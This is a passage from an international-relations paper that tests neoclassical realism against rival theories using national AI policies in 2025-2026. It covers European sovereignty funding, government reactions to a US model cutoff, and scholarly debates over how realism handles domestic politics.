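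French AI policy fits that history. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced in June 2026 that the domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, would replace the American data company Palantir with the French firm ChapsVision. He also promised a sovereign chatbot for about a million state employees and argued that France could not accept new strategic dependencies in digital technology.

Britain has relied more on American companies and on its expertise in testing their models. In September 2025 it signed a Tech Prosperity Deal with the United States, and American technology companies promised £31 billion of investment. Washington paused work on the deal that December because of other trade disputes. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models jointly with its American counterpart, as it did with Kimi K3 in July 2026. This cooperation helps British officials understand what the best models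 can do, but it does not guarantee that British hospitals can use them.

Factors other than strategic culture may also help explain the contrast between Britain and France. Britain had a leading AI company, DeepMind, but Google bought it in 2014, nine years before Mistral was founded. The British government therefore could not back it as a national champion, even if officials wanted to. France can also share costs with its EU partners, while Britain left the EU in 2020. Britain gets its nuclear missiles from the United States, so its dependence on Washington reflects its international position as well as its strategic culture. The comparison suggests that strategic culture matters but can't separate its effect from these other causes.

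### India and South Korea

India's programme prioritises using AI over matching the leaders in the field. The IndiaAI Mission subsidises shared processors, and Sarvam, which the government chose in 2025 to build a national model, trains its models on Indian languages for uses such as health and education. This fits Narendra Modi's emphasis on access to AI. However, India's income per head would make a frontier programme hard to afford under any prime minister, so leader images explain less here than they seem to. India has also accepted help from different partners. The UAE is financing a supercomputer there, and India joined Pax Silica at the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi.

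South Korea can spend more per person, and its companies Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which the leaders need for advanced AI chips. In August 2025 the government chose five teams to build national models and planned to eliminate the weaker ones through regular evaluations. In January 2026 officials dropped two teams, including one led by the internet company Naver, whose model had reused a component from Alibaba's Qwen. South Korean governments have set performance targets for favoured business groups since the 1960s, and the companies are used to accepting public money on those terms. State-society relations therefore explain the programme's form well.

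Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls South Korea, India and Singapore "technological swing states", meaning middle powers with technical ability and some freedom to choose between the American and Chinese sides. Tran identifies three strategies among them:

- **Delay and hedging** means putting off commitments while it is unclear whose technology and rules will prevail.
- **Selective alignment** means siding with one power on some matters and keeping options open on others.
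- **Normative intermediation** means helping rival systems work together, for example by certifying AI products in a way that both sides trust.

Tran argues that a government that commits too early may get locked into technology or rules that later lose out. When clarity is low, meaning a government cannot tell which side will prevail, waiting may be sensible even if it has the money to act. But South Korea has committed itself on hardware. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply the government and several large companies with more than 260,000 chips.

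### How governments reacted in June 2026

The American order did not exempt allies at first. In Britain, the MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, called AI capability the central question for Britain's national security. Former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI in France to electricity, and warned that other countries can unplug infrastructure they control. France's AI minister, Anne Le Hénanff, was more hopeful, and told the radio station RTL that she thought the suspension would help Europe reduce its technological dependence (*L'IA ce n'est pas le Far West*, 2026).

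At the G7 summit in Evian, Macron asked for access to American frontier models and prepared for a refusal. He called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of these models, but described their response as "strictly nationalist", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). He warned that American AI companies could lose value if access to their models could disappear overnight, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that he explored letting "trusted partners" use the most advanced models.

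The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto concluded that G7 members meant to pursue both sovereignty and cooperation. Others called for wider alliances, including Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, who wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

Washington soon relented. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5, and international access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The exemption resembled what Macron had asked for, but there is no public evidence that his request caused it.

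### Money for European sovereignty

European governments announced several measures around this time, and private investors added more money.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June | European Commission's technological sovereignty package | Target of €422 billion over a decade, mostly without agreed financing |
| 16 June | French AI funding | €655 million |
| 30 July | Bidding for up to seven EU AI "gigafactories" | €10 billion of public money on offer and €20 billion of private money sought |
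| September | Funding round for Mistral | €3 billion, led by Samsung and the Scaleup Europe Fund |
| 2 December | European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) | More than €1 billion at the start |

The cut-off cannot have caused all of this. The Commission published its sovereignty package nine days before it. The French government announced its funding four days after the cut-off, on the eve of a big technology fair, so officials had probably planned it already. The EU had intended since 2025 to build four or five gigafactories, which are data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The cut-off may have raised that number and certainly made the plans easier to defend.

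The measures are also small or uncertain. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the seven sites would more than double the computing power of the EU's 19 existing AI data centres. But *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion of the €30 billion was committed, and the chips will still be American. Under the Commission's proposed cloud rules, only about a tenth of public contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and blamed pressure from Washington.

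ITPro's *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round* reports that the round valued Mistral at €21 billion. The round was a record for a European technology company's share sale, but Anthropic was worth about forty times as much as Mistral that summer. One of the largest investors was South Korean, so a national champion need not be purely national.

EFAI, a planned European AI research laboratory, is the best evidence of a joint response. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) lists Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland as its initiators, together with the European Commission. It will be a non-profit that combines public computing power with private investment. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026).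 Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as its expected start. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026, so EFAI's budget is closer to that of a university institute than of a frontier AI company.

### Did a clearer threat make policies alike?

Neoclassical realists expect similarly placed states to behave more alike as the threat becomes clearer. This partly happened in Europe. Poland has long relied on the United States for its security and France has long been wary of doing so, yet both joined EFAI. Another possible explanation is that both belong to the EU, where the Commission already had money, rules and staff for joint projects. Britain, which is outside the EU, was not among EFAI's seven founders.

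National policies show less sign of converging beyond Europe. The UAE and South Korea did not need a new policy after June, since the UAE had already chosen closeness to Washington and South Korea was already building its own models. Their programmes and Europe's began with different aims, and no comparable joint project has brought them together.

The 12 June cut-off showed that Washington was willing to withdraw a model and could do it within hours, but the best response remained open to dispute. A government could reasonably conclude that it needed its own models, or that it should move closer to Washington and become one of the trusted partners. The exemption of 26 June gave some encouragement to governments that favoured the second option. A clearer threat therefore need not lead governments to adopt the same policy.

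The danger also passed quickly. Foreign users had Fable 5 back within three weeks, and leaders again had room to put budgets and elections first. Europe's modest spending doesn't fit Schweller's idea of underbalancing, which requires a dangerous aggressor that no one can appease, because the United States is an ally that soon changed course. Some experts also think that spending little on frontier models is sensible. Sandra Wachter, of the University of Oxford, told Fortune that Europe might do better with smaller, more efficient models, and questioned the cost of racing if the gap amounts to a few percentage points. Ahmed and Chorev (2026), in *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, expect the gap between middle and great powers to grow, and advise governments to manage their dependence instead of trying to escape it.

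Satellite navigation suggests that convergence may take much longer. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China each built or restored their own system, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars, and Europe's Galileo began offering services only in December 2016. Woodward and Rogoyski see a close parallel with AI, because even allies did not fully trust American assurances. But a frontier model can fall behind within months, while a navigation satellite stays useful for a decade or more, so governments that copy the leaders in AI would have to keep spending to keep up.

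## Does neoclassical realism explain these cases better than its rivals?

Neoclassical realism can explain better than structural realism why governments in the same contest deal so differently with the companies that own AI. But it has no advantage over liberal theory, which starts from what domestic groups want, in explaining why Washington discussed taking shares in OpenAI. China's early controls on releasing models fit the nature of its regime better than they fit anything its leaders have said about a race. Some critics consider the comparison unfair because they think neoclassical realists have borrowed their rivals' arguments.

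### Is it still realism?

Jeffrey Legro and Andrew Moravcsik made this objection a year after Rose named the theory. Legro and Moravcsik (1999), in *Is Anybody Still a Realist?*, argued that a school of thought is useful only if it rules something out. They reduced realism to three assumptions:

- States are rational, unified actors with no authority above them.
- Their goals are fixed and conflict with one another.
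- Their material resources determine who prevails.

Nearly every theory of international politics accepts the first assumption, so the other two distinguish realism. A scholar who explains a policy by what a particular society wants has dropped the second and is using liberal theory (a school of thought, not a political position). One who explains it by what officials believe, whatever the real balance of resources, has dropped the third and is using what Legro and Moravcsik call "epistemic" theory.

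Zakaria's study of American expansion was one of Legro and Moravcsik's main examples. Its argument depends on the government's ability to extract resources, but Zakaria had no general theory of why that ability rises or falls, and drew on technology, ideology, institutions, parties, culture and race to explain it. Several of these explanations, such as the power of Congress to restrain a president, are common in the liberal argument that democracies rarely fight one another. Legro and Moravcsik therefore counted the book's findings as support for liberal theory.

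Legro and Moravcsik also said a strict realist should expect states in similar situations to extract a similar share of their societies' resources. AI provides a rough test. The Chinese state contributed to DeepSeek's October funding round, while Washington left the Stargate project to private companies. But China is behind and short of chips, so its government may have to contribute more whatever its domestic politics. If the difference remained after allowing for that, Legro and Moravcsik would count it against realism, while neoclassical realists would count it in favour of their version of realism.

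The label matters because it affects which explanations scholars test. According to Legro and Moravcsik, the new realists mostly compared their work with Waltz's and seldom with liberal theories. Legro and Moravcsik did not object to combining causes, but they disliked the usual practice of starting with power and adding domestic factors to explain whatever is left over. Anything that both could explain is then attributed to power. China's draft controls on AI exports, for example, could come from rivalry with the United States or from the Communist Party's wish to supervise a powerful industry. An analyst who starts with the rivalry and finds it sufficient will never examine the Party's wish for supervision. Legro and Moravcsik would first work out what each government wants and believes, and only then use resources to explain how governments bargain.

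At least five scholars defended realism in print or in correspondence. In a 2000 exchange with Legro and Moravcsik, Wohlforth argued that leaders' assessments follow real power more closely than political scientists' crude indicators do, so studying those assessments is still a way of studying power. He added that preferences and beliefs are just as hard to measure, and that no existing theory of beliefs could have explained the Cold War better. Legro and Moravcsik replied that if nobody can measure power accurately, scholars can only infer from the outcome that perceptions reflected it. They also noted that none of their critics had proposed a different set of core assumptions.

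This difficulty also applies to AI, though to a lesser degree. Analysts can count chips and test models, but two indexes differed by several months on how far Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models. An official who thought China had almost caught up and one who thought it was half a year behind could each cite a credible measurement.

Brian Rathbun argued in *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2008) that no school has an exclusive claim to domestic politics or ideas, and that each may use them if it adapts them to its own theory. For realists, that means using them to explain mistakes. The international system makes some policies better than others for a state in a given position, and when a government departs from the ideal policy, domestic politics or ideas are generally the cause. Rathbun warned realists against using domestic factors merely to account for whatever structure leaves unexplained.

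Rathbun's approach is the neatest answer to Legro and Moravcsik, but it requires knowing what the ideal policy is. Nobody can yet show whether the United States would do best to buy from AI companies, own part of them or take them over, so most choices among these can't count as mistakes. The approach works better for narrower decisions. The formal records of the Anthropic dispute do not show that officials considered a milder measure than the designation, which looks like a mistake on most assumptions about American interests.

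Several contributors to the forum by Meibauer and colleagues were less worried about the boundaries between schools. Gustav Meibauer called the charge of stealing concepts "epistemologically shaky", and Tudor Onea borrowed Deng Xiaoping's remark that a cat's colour does not matter if it catches mice. Jennifer Sterling-Folker described theory-building as an ongoing conversation among scholars, with no fixed core that critics could hold them to. That may accurately describe how scholars work, but it gives outsiders no way to tell whether the theory is wrong.

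Nicholas Kitchen, in the same forum, took the criticism more seriously and wanted a clear statement of which variables matter most. His 2010 article had already quoted Stephen Walt's complaint that neoclassical realism "has given up generality and predictive power" for the sake of accurate description. Kitchen defended the theory there partly by proposing a single filter, strategic ideas.

### Can the theory say when domestic factors matter?

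Narizny (2017), in *On Systemic Paradigms and Domestic Politics*, objected to the logic of neoclassical realism. Liberal theory begins with what groups in society want, while neoclassical realism begins with international pressure and places domestic factors between that pressure and policy. Narizny argues that scholars can't give international pressure priority while also letting an open-ended list of domestic factors change its effects, and that any rule for deciding which prevails will be arbitrary.

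In the 2018 exchange by Fiammenghi and colleagues, Narizny criticized the exception that Taliaferro, Lobell and Ripsman make for leaders who face an "immediate" threat of losing power, and asked whether "immediate" means two weeks, two months or two years. A British government can fall at almost any time, and an American president faces congressional elections every two years. The rule also depends on what the leader privately believes about the damage to security, which in Narizny's view makes it impossible to falsify.

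The American debate about equity stakes shows the problem. Trump praised the idea in June 2026, five months before congressional elections that could weaken him but not remove him from office. A neoclassical realist could apply the exception or not, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either choice.

Taliaferro, Lobell and Ripsman replied to a different part of the critique, denying that realists must treat all states as having the same preferences. States want many things, they wrote, but all put security first because they need it to obtain the rest. Narizny called this contradictory, since a system that makes states seek security "above all" has determined their interests. The two claims seem compatible to the extent that states can share a first priority and differ on lower ones. But few AI decisions in 2026 put any state's survival at stake, so the shared priority does not explain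 most of them.

Davide Fiammenghi defended Waltz rather than neoclassical realism, and found many more hypotheses in Waltz's work than the three Narizny mentioned. One is that states, except small and poorly endowed ones, try to depend less on others economically. Another is that states broaden their interests and become more active abroad as they grow stronger. The first would explain much of French and Chinese AI policy without any domestic filter. Narizny did not object to such hypotheses but distinguished strategies, which are means, from preferences, which are ends. The same distinction applies to a government stake in OpenAI, which might be a means of staying ahead of China or a way of sharing wealth for its own sake.

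Kitchen answered in the forum that how much domestic factors matter depends on how restrictive the international environment is. This meets Narizny's demand for a rule, and events could contradict it. So far, events have tested the rule only at the less restrictive end, because no AI danger has yet been both near and obvious to everyone.

*Kenneth Waltz, Adam Smith and the Limits of Science* argues that neoclassical realists must choose between recording anomalies that structural realism can't explain and looking for law-like patterns in how different kinds of state behave. The second goes beyond what Waltz thought a theory of international politics could do. A claim about government control of AI companies, such as "governments with little capacity avoid compulsion", is of the second kind, so those who make it can't also defend it by citing Waltz's modesty about explaining particular decisions.

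### Outcomes that would separate the theories

Many events of 2025 and 2026 fit several theories at once, so the useful evidence is an outcome that a rival theory predicts and neoclassical realism does not.

| Rival | What drives policy | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Structural realism | Relative power | Washington and Beijing reach the same degree of control even if the threat stays unclear and their domestic politics stay different |
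| Liberal theory | The demands of domestic groups | A government under strong foreign pressure adopts a goal that has nothing to do with its rival, and drops it when a different coalition wins |
| Type of capitalism or regime | Lasting institutions | Differences between countries stay as wide in a grave and obvious emergency as in calmer times |
| Leaders' personal style | Temperament and loyalties | A leader's likes and dislikes decide even slow, routine matters |

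### Structural realism and the narrowing gap

American and Chinese methods have moved closer from opposite directions. Washington has begun buying stakes in companies and controlling models, while Beijing has gone from punishing technology founders to courting them and buying minority shares. Both governments are also restricting what foreigners can obtain from their AI industries. A structural realist would expect two great powers competing closely to become more alike.

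Neoclassical realists also expect convergence when a threat becomes clearer, and this threat did, at least in part. Anthropic's Mythos made the danger from AI hacking much more concrete in the spring of 2026, and American officials moved furthest on release controls, the instrument best suited to that danger. The convergence is therefore good evidence that foreign pressure matters, but it doesn't show which of the two realist theories is right.

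The similarity also arises partly because the scale of state control places both governments at the level of release controls. Yet neither copied the other, and their motives had little in common, since Beijing was policing content and Washington feared hackers. Above that level they still differ, because no Chinese developer has publicly refused the state's terms and sued, as Anthropic did.

Structural realists find the exclusion of Anthropic harder to explain, because a state competing closely with a rival should want to keep every capable supplier. They could argue that the government gave up Claude in military systems in exchange for control, but the ban at civilian agencies had no obvious military purpose. Waltz never claimed to explain single decisions of this kind, so other theories have to explain why governments treat AI companies differently.

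### Liberal theory and the equity stakes

The proposed stakes in OpenAI and its competitors are the strongest evidence for liberal theory because, unlike the government's purchases in mining and chips, the proposals grew out of domestic demands. Either kind of realist could explain the mining and chip purchases.

In Onea's version of neoclassical realism, leaders choose a strategy and then seek support for it, but here the domestic demand seems to have come first, as liberal theorists would expect. Onea's order would still be right if officials had privately planned the stakes to win consent for the race with China, but no published document shows that they did.

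The executive order of 2 June on testing models for hacking abilities fits Onea's account better. Officials began with a security problem and then weakened the measure to meet companies' objections. Liberal theorists, who explain policy by organised interests, could say that the companies got what they wanted. But they would also have to explain why the Commerce Department imposed a much harsher control on one of those companies ten days later.

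Liberal theorists face the same difficulty over chip exports. The administration eased its controls before the May summit and tightened them in November, although chipmakers wanted foreign sales throughout. To explain the reversal, a liberal theorist would have to show that a different group had become dominant in Washington. Legro and Moravcsik criticised Zakaria for having no theory of when a government can extract more from its society. Unless liberal theorists can predict which interests will prevail, they are open to much the same criticism.

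Narizny points out that in the liberal account, governments do adjust to pressure from other states, although critics sometimes suggest that liberals ignore the outside world. Taliaferro and his co-authors had cited the very different countries that joined the war on terror as proof that international pressure overrides domestic preferences. Narizny answered that Washington needed only to persuade Australia but had to give Pakistan enormous sums in aid, because the two wanted different things. The contrast between the UAE and France is similar. A liberal would ask what Emirati and French leaders each wanted from Washington, while a realist would begin with the UAE's need for American protection.

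### Type of capitalism and regime

Political economists often explain a country's industrial policy by its type of capitalism. Peter Hall and David Soskice, for example, distinguish liberal market economies such as the United States and Britain, where companies deal with one another mainly through markets, from coordinated ones such as Germany and Japan, where they rely more on lasting relationships with banks, unions and other firms. South Korea's contest to build a national AI model fits this general explanation.

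A country's type of capitalism explains the American case badly. The United States is the standard example of a liberal market economy, yet within little more than a year its government announced stakes in about forty companies. American capitalism did not change type in that time. Slow-changing institutions can help explain lasting differences between countries, but not a sudden change within one of them. Johansen and Kruck found the same when they studied how the Pentagon's control over military AI experts kept changing.

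Regime type is a stronger rival explanation, especially for China. Neoclassical realists would expect the tightest control where leaders think a rival state could soon gain a lasting lead in AI. Beijing has controlled the release of models since 2023, longer than Washington, although its official plans are mostly about applications and contain little about AGI. The Chinese Communist Party depends on controlling information, so it has reason to license chatbots whether or not China has a foreign rival.

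A neoclassical realist could call the Party's fear for its own position a domestic filter, like government vulnerability in Schweller's account of underbalancing. But a filter is supposed to change the effect of outside pressure. If the Party would have licensed chatbots without any American competition, its fear is the main cause of the policy, and calling it a filter overstates the role of the international system. Foreign pressure explains other parts of Chinese policy better, such as the push to use domestic chips.

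Regime theorists also expect a democracy's courts to keep protecting companies in an emergency. The Supreme Court did so when it ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills, but no statute authorized that seizure, whereas one had authorized Wilson's takeover of the railways. A democracy can therefore impose heavy control when its legislature agrees, as neoclassical realists would expect under severe pressure. It usually does so through law and with compensation, and regime theorists explain this difference from autocracies more directly.

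### The personal style of leaders

Trump's conduct could suggest a personal explanation. He attacked Intel and Anthropic, then within months made a deal with Intel and dined with the head of Anthropic. He also renamed AI because he disliked the word "artificial".

Neoclassical realists already consider leaders, but mainly their beliefs about power and threats, which they expect to matter most in a crisis. A theory of personal style better explains the new name, since no foreign threat or deadline required it. The ban on Anthropic in civilian agencies may be another example. Few would dispute that temperament affected both decisions, but the renaming had little practical effect and a court struck down the ban.

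Leadership style explains the larger changes poorly. Xi Jinping led China both when regulators punished Alibaba and when the government promised to support private entrepreneurs. Trump rejected a stricter plan for early access to models in May 2026, and in June his administration imposed export controls on Anthropic. A constant temperament can't account for these reversals by itself, and calling a leader unpredictable doesn't help an analyst predict them.

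### Why the evidence is hard to use

There are very few cases to compare, since only the United States and China have several frontier AI companies to control. Scoring perception, capacity and social consent as low, medium or high gives 27 possible combinations, most of which will never occur. The cases also influence one another. American chip controls shape Chinese policy, and the June 2026 order to Anthropic affected every allied government on the same day.

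Researchers can get more evidence by comparing decisions within one country. The Pentagon's demand, the June export controls and the proposed stakes came from the same administration in the same year, so differences between them can't be due to the constitution or the type of capitalism. This method doesn't help with filters that hardly change, such as strategic culture.

Hindsight is a more serious problem because researchers can avoid it and often don't. Once French and Emirati policies are known, a researcher can easily explain the first by strategic culture and the second by extractive capacity. Another could explain the UAE's choices by Sheikh Tahnoon's beliefs, and the theory would not rule that out. Besides fixing the filters, the scores and the rule for combining them in advance, researchers could guard against this by giving the documents to coders who do not know what the government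 went on to do.

Secrecy both limits and distorts the comparison. Much of what outsiders know about the Anthropic dispute comes from court records, including internal memoranda and emails, while much of what they know about Beijing's summer talks on restricting access to models comes from unnamed sources. American policy may therefore look more quarrelsome than Chinese policy partly because American quarrels leave public evidence. An analyst who relied on the published record would tend to find domestic politics in Washington and central direction in Beijing, even if that contrast were inaccurate.

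The pressure also changes while scholars are studying it. At the pace METR has measured, the length of task that models can handle grows about tenfold in a year. A score for the pressure on Washington in January 2026 would have been out of date by December, and a policy that looked excessive in January might have looked prudent by then. Governments' own policies also change the pressure. American chip controls, for instance, altered the competition that had prompted them.

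Another difficulty is that neoclassical realists' central claim is that international pressure prevails in the long run, but they do not say how long that is. They can therefore attribute any lasting difference between governments to the short run and any convergence to the international system. To make the claim testable, researchers would have to say in advance how many years they are prepared to wait for governments to converge.
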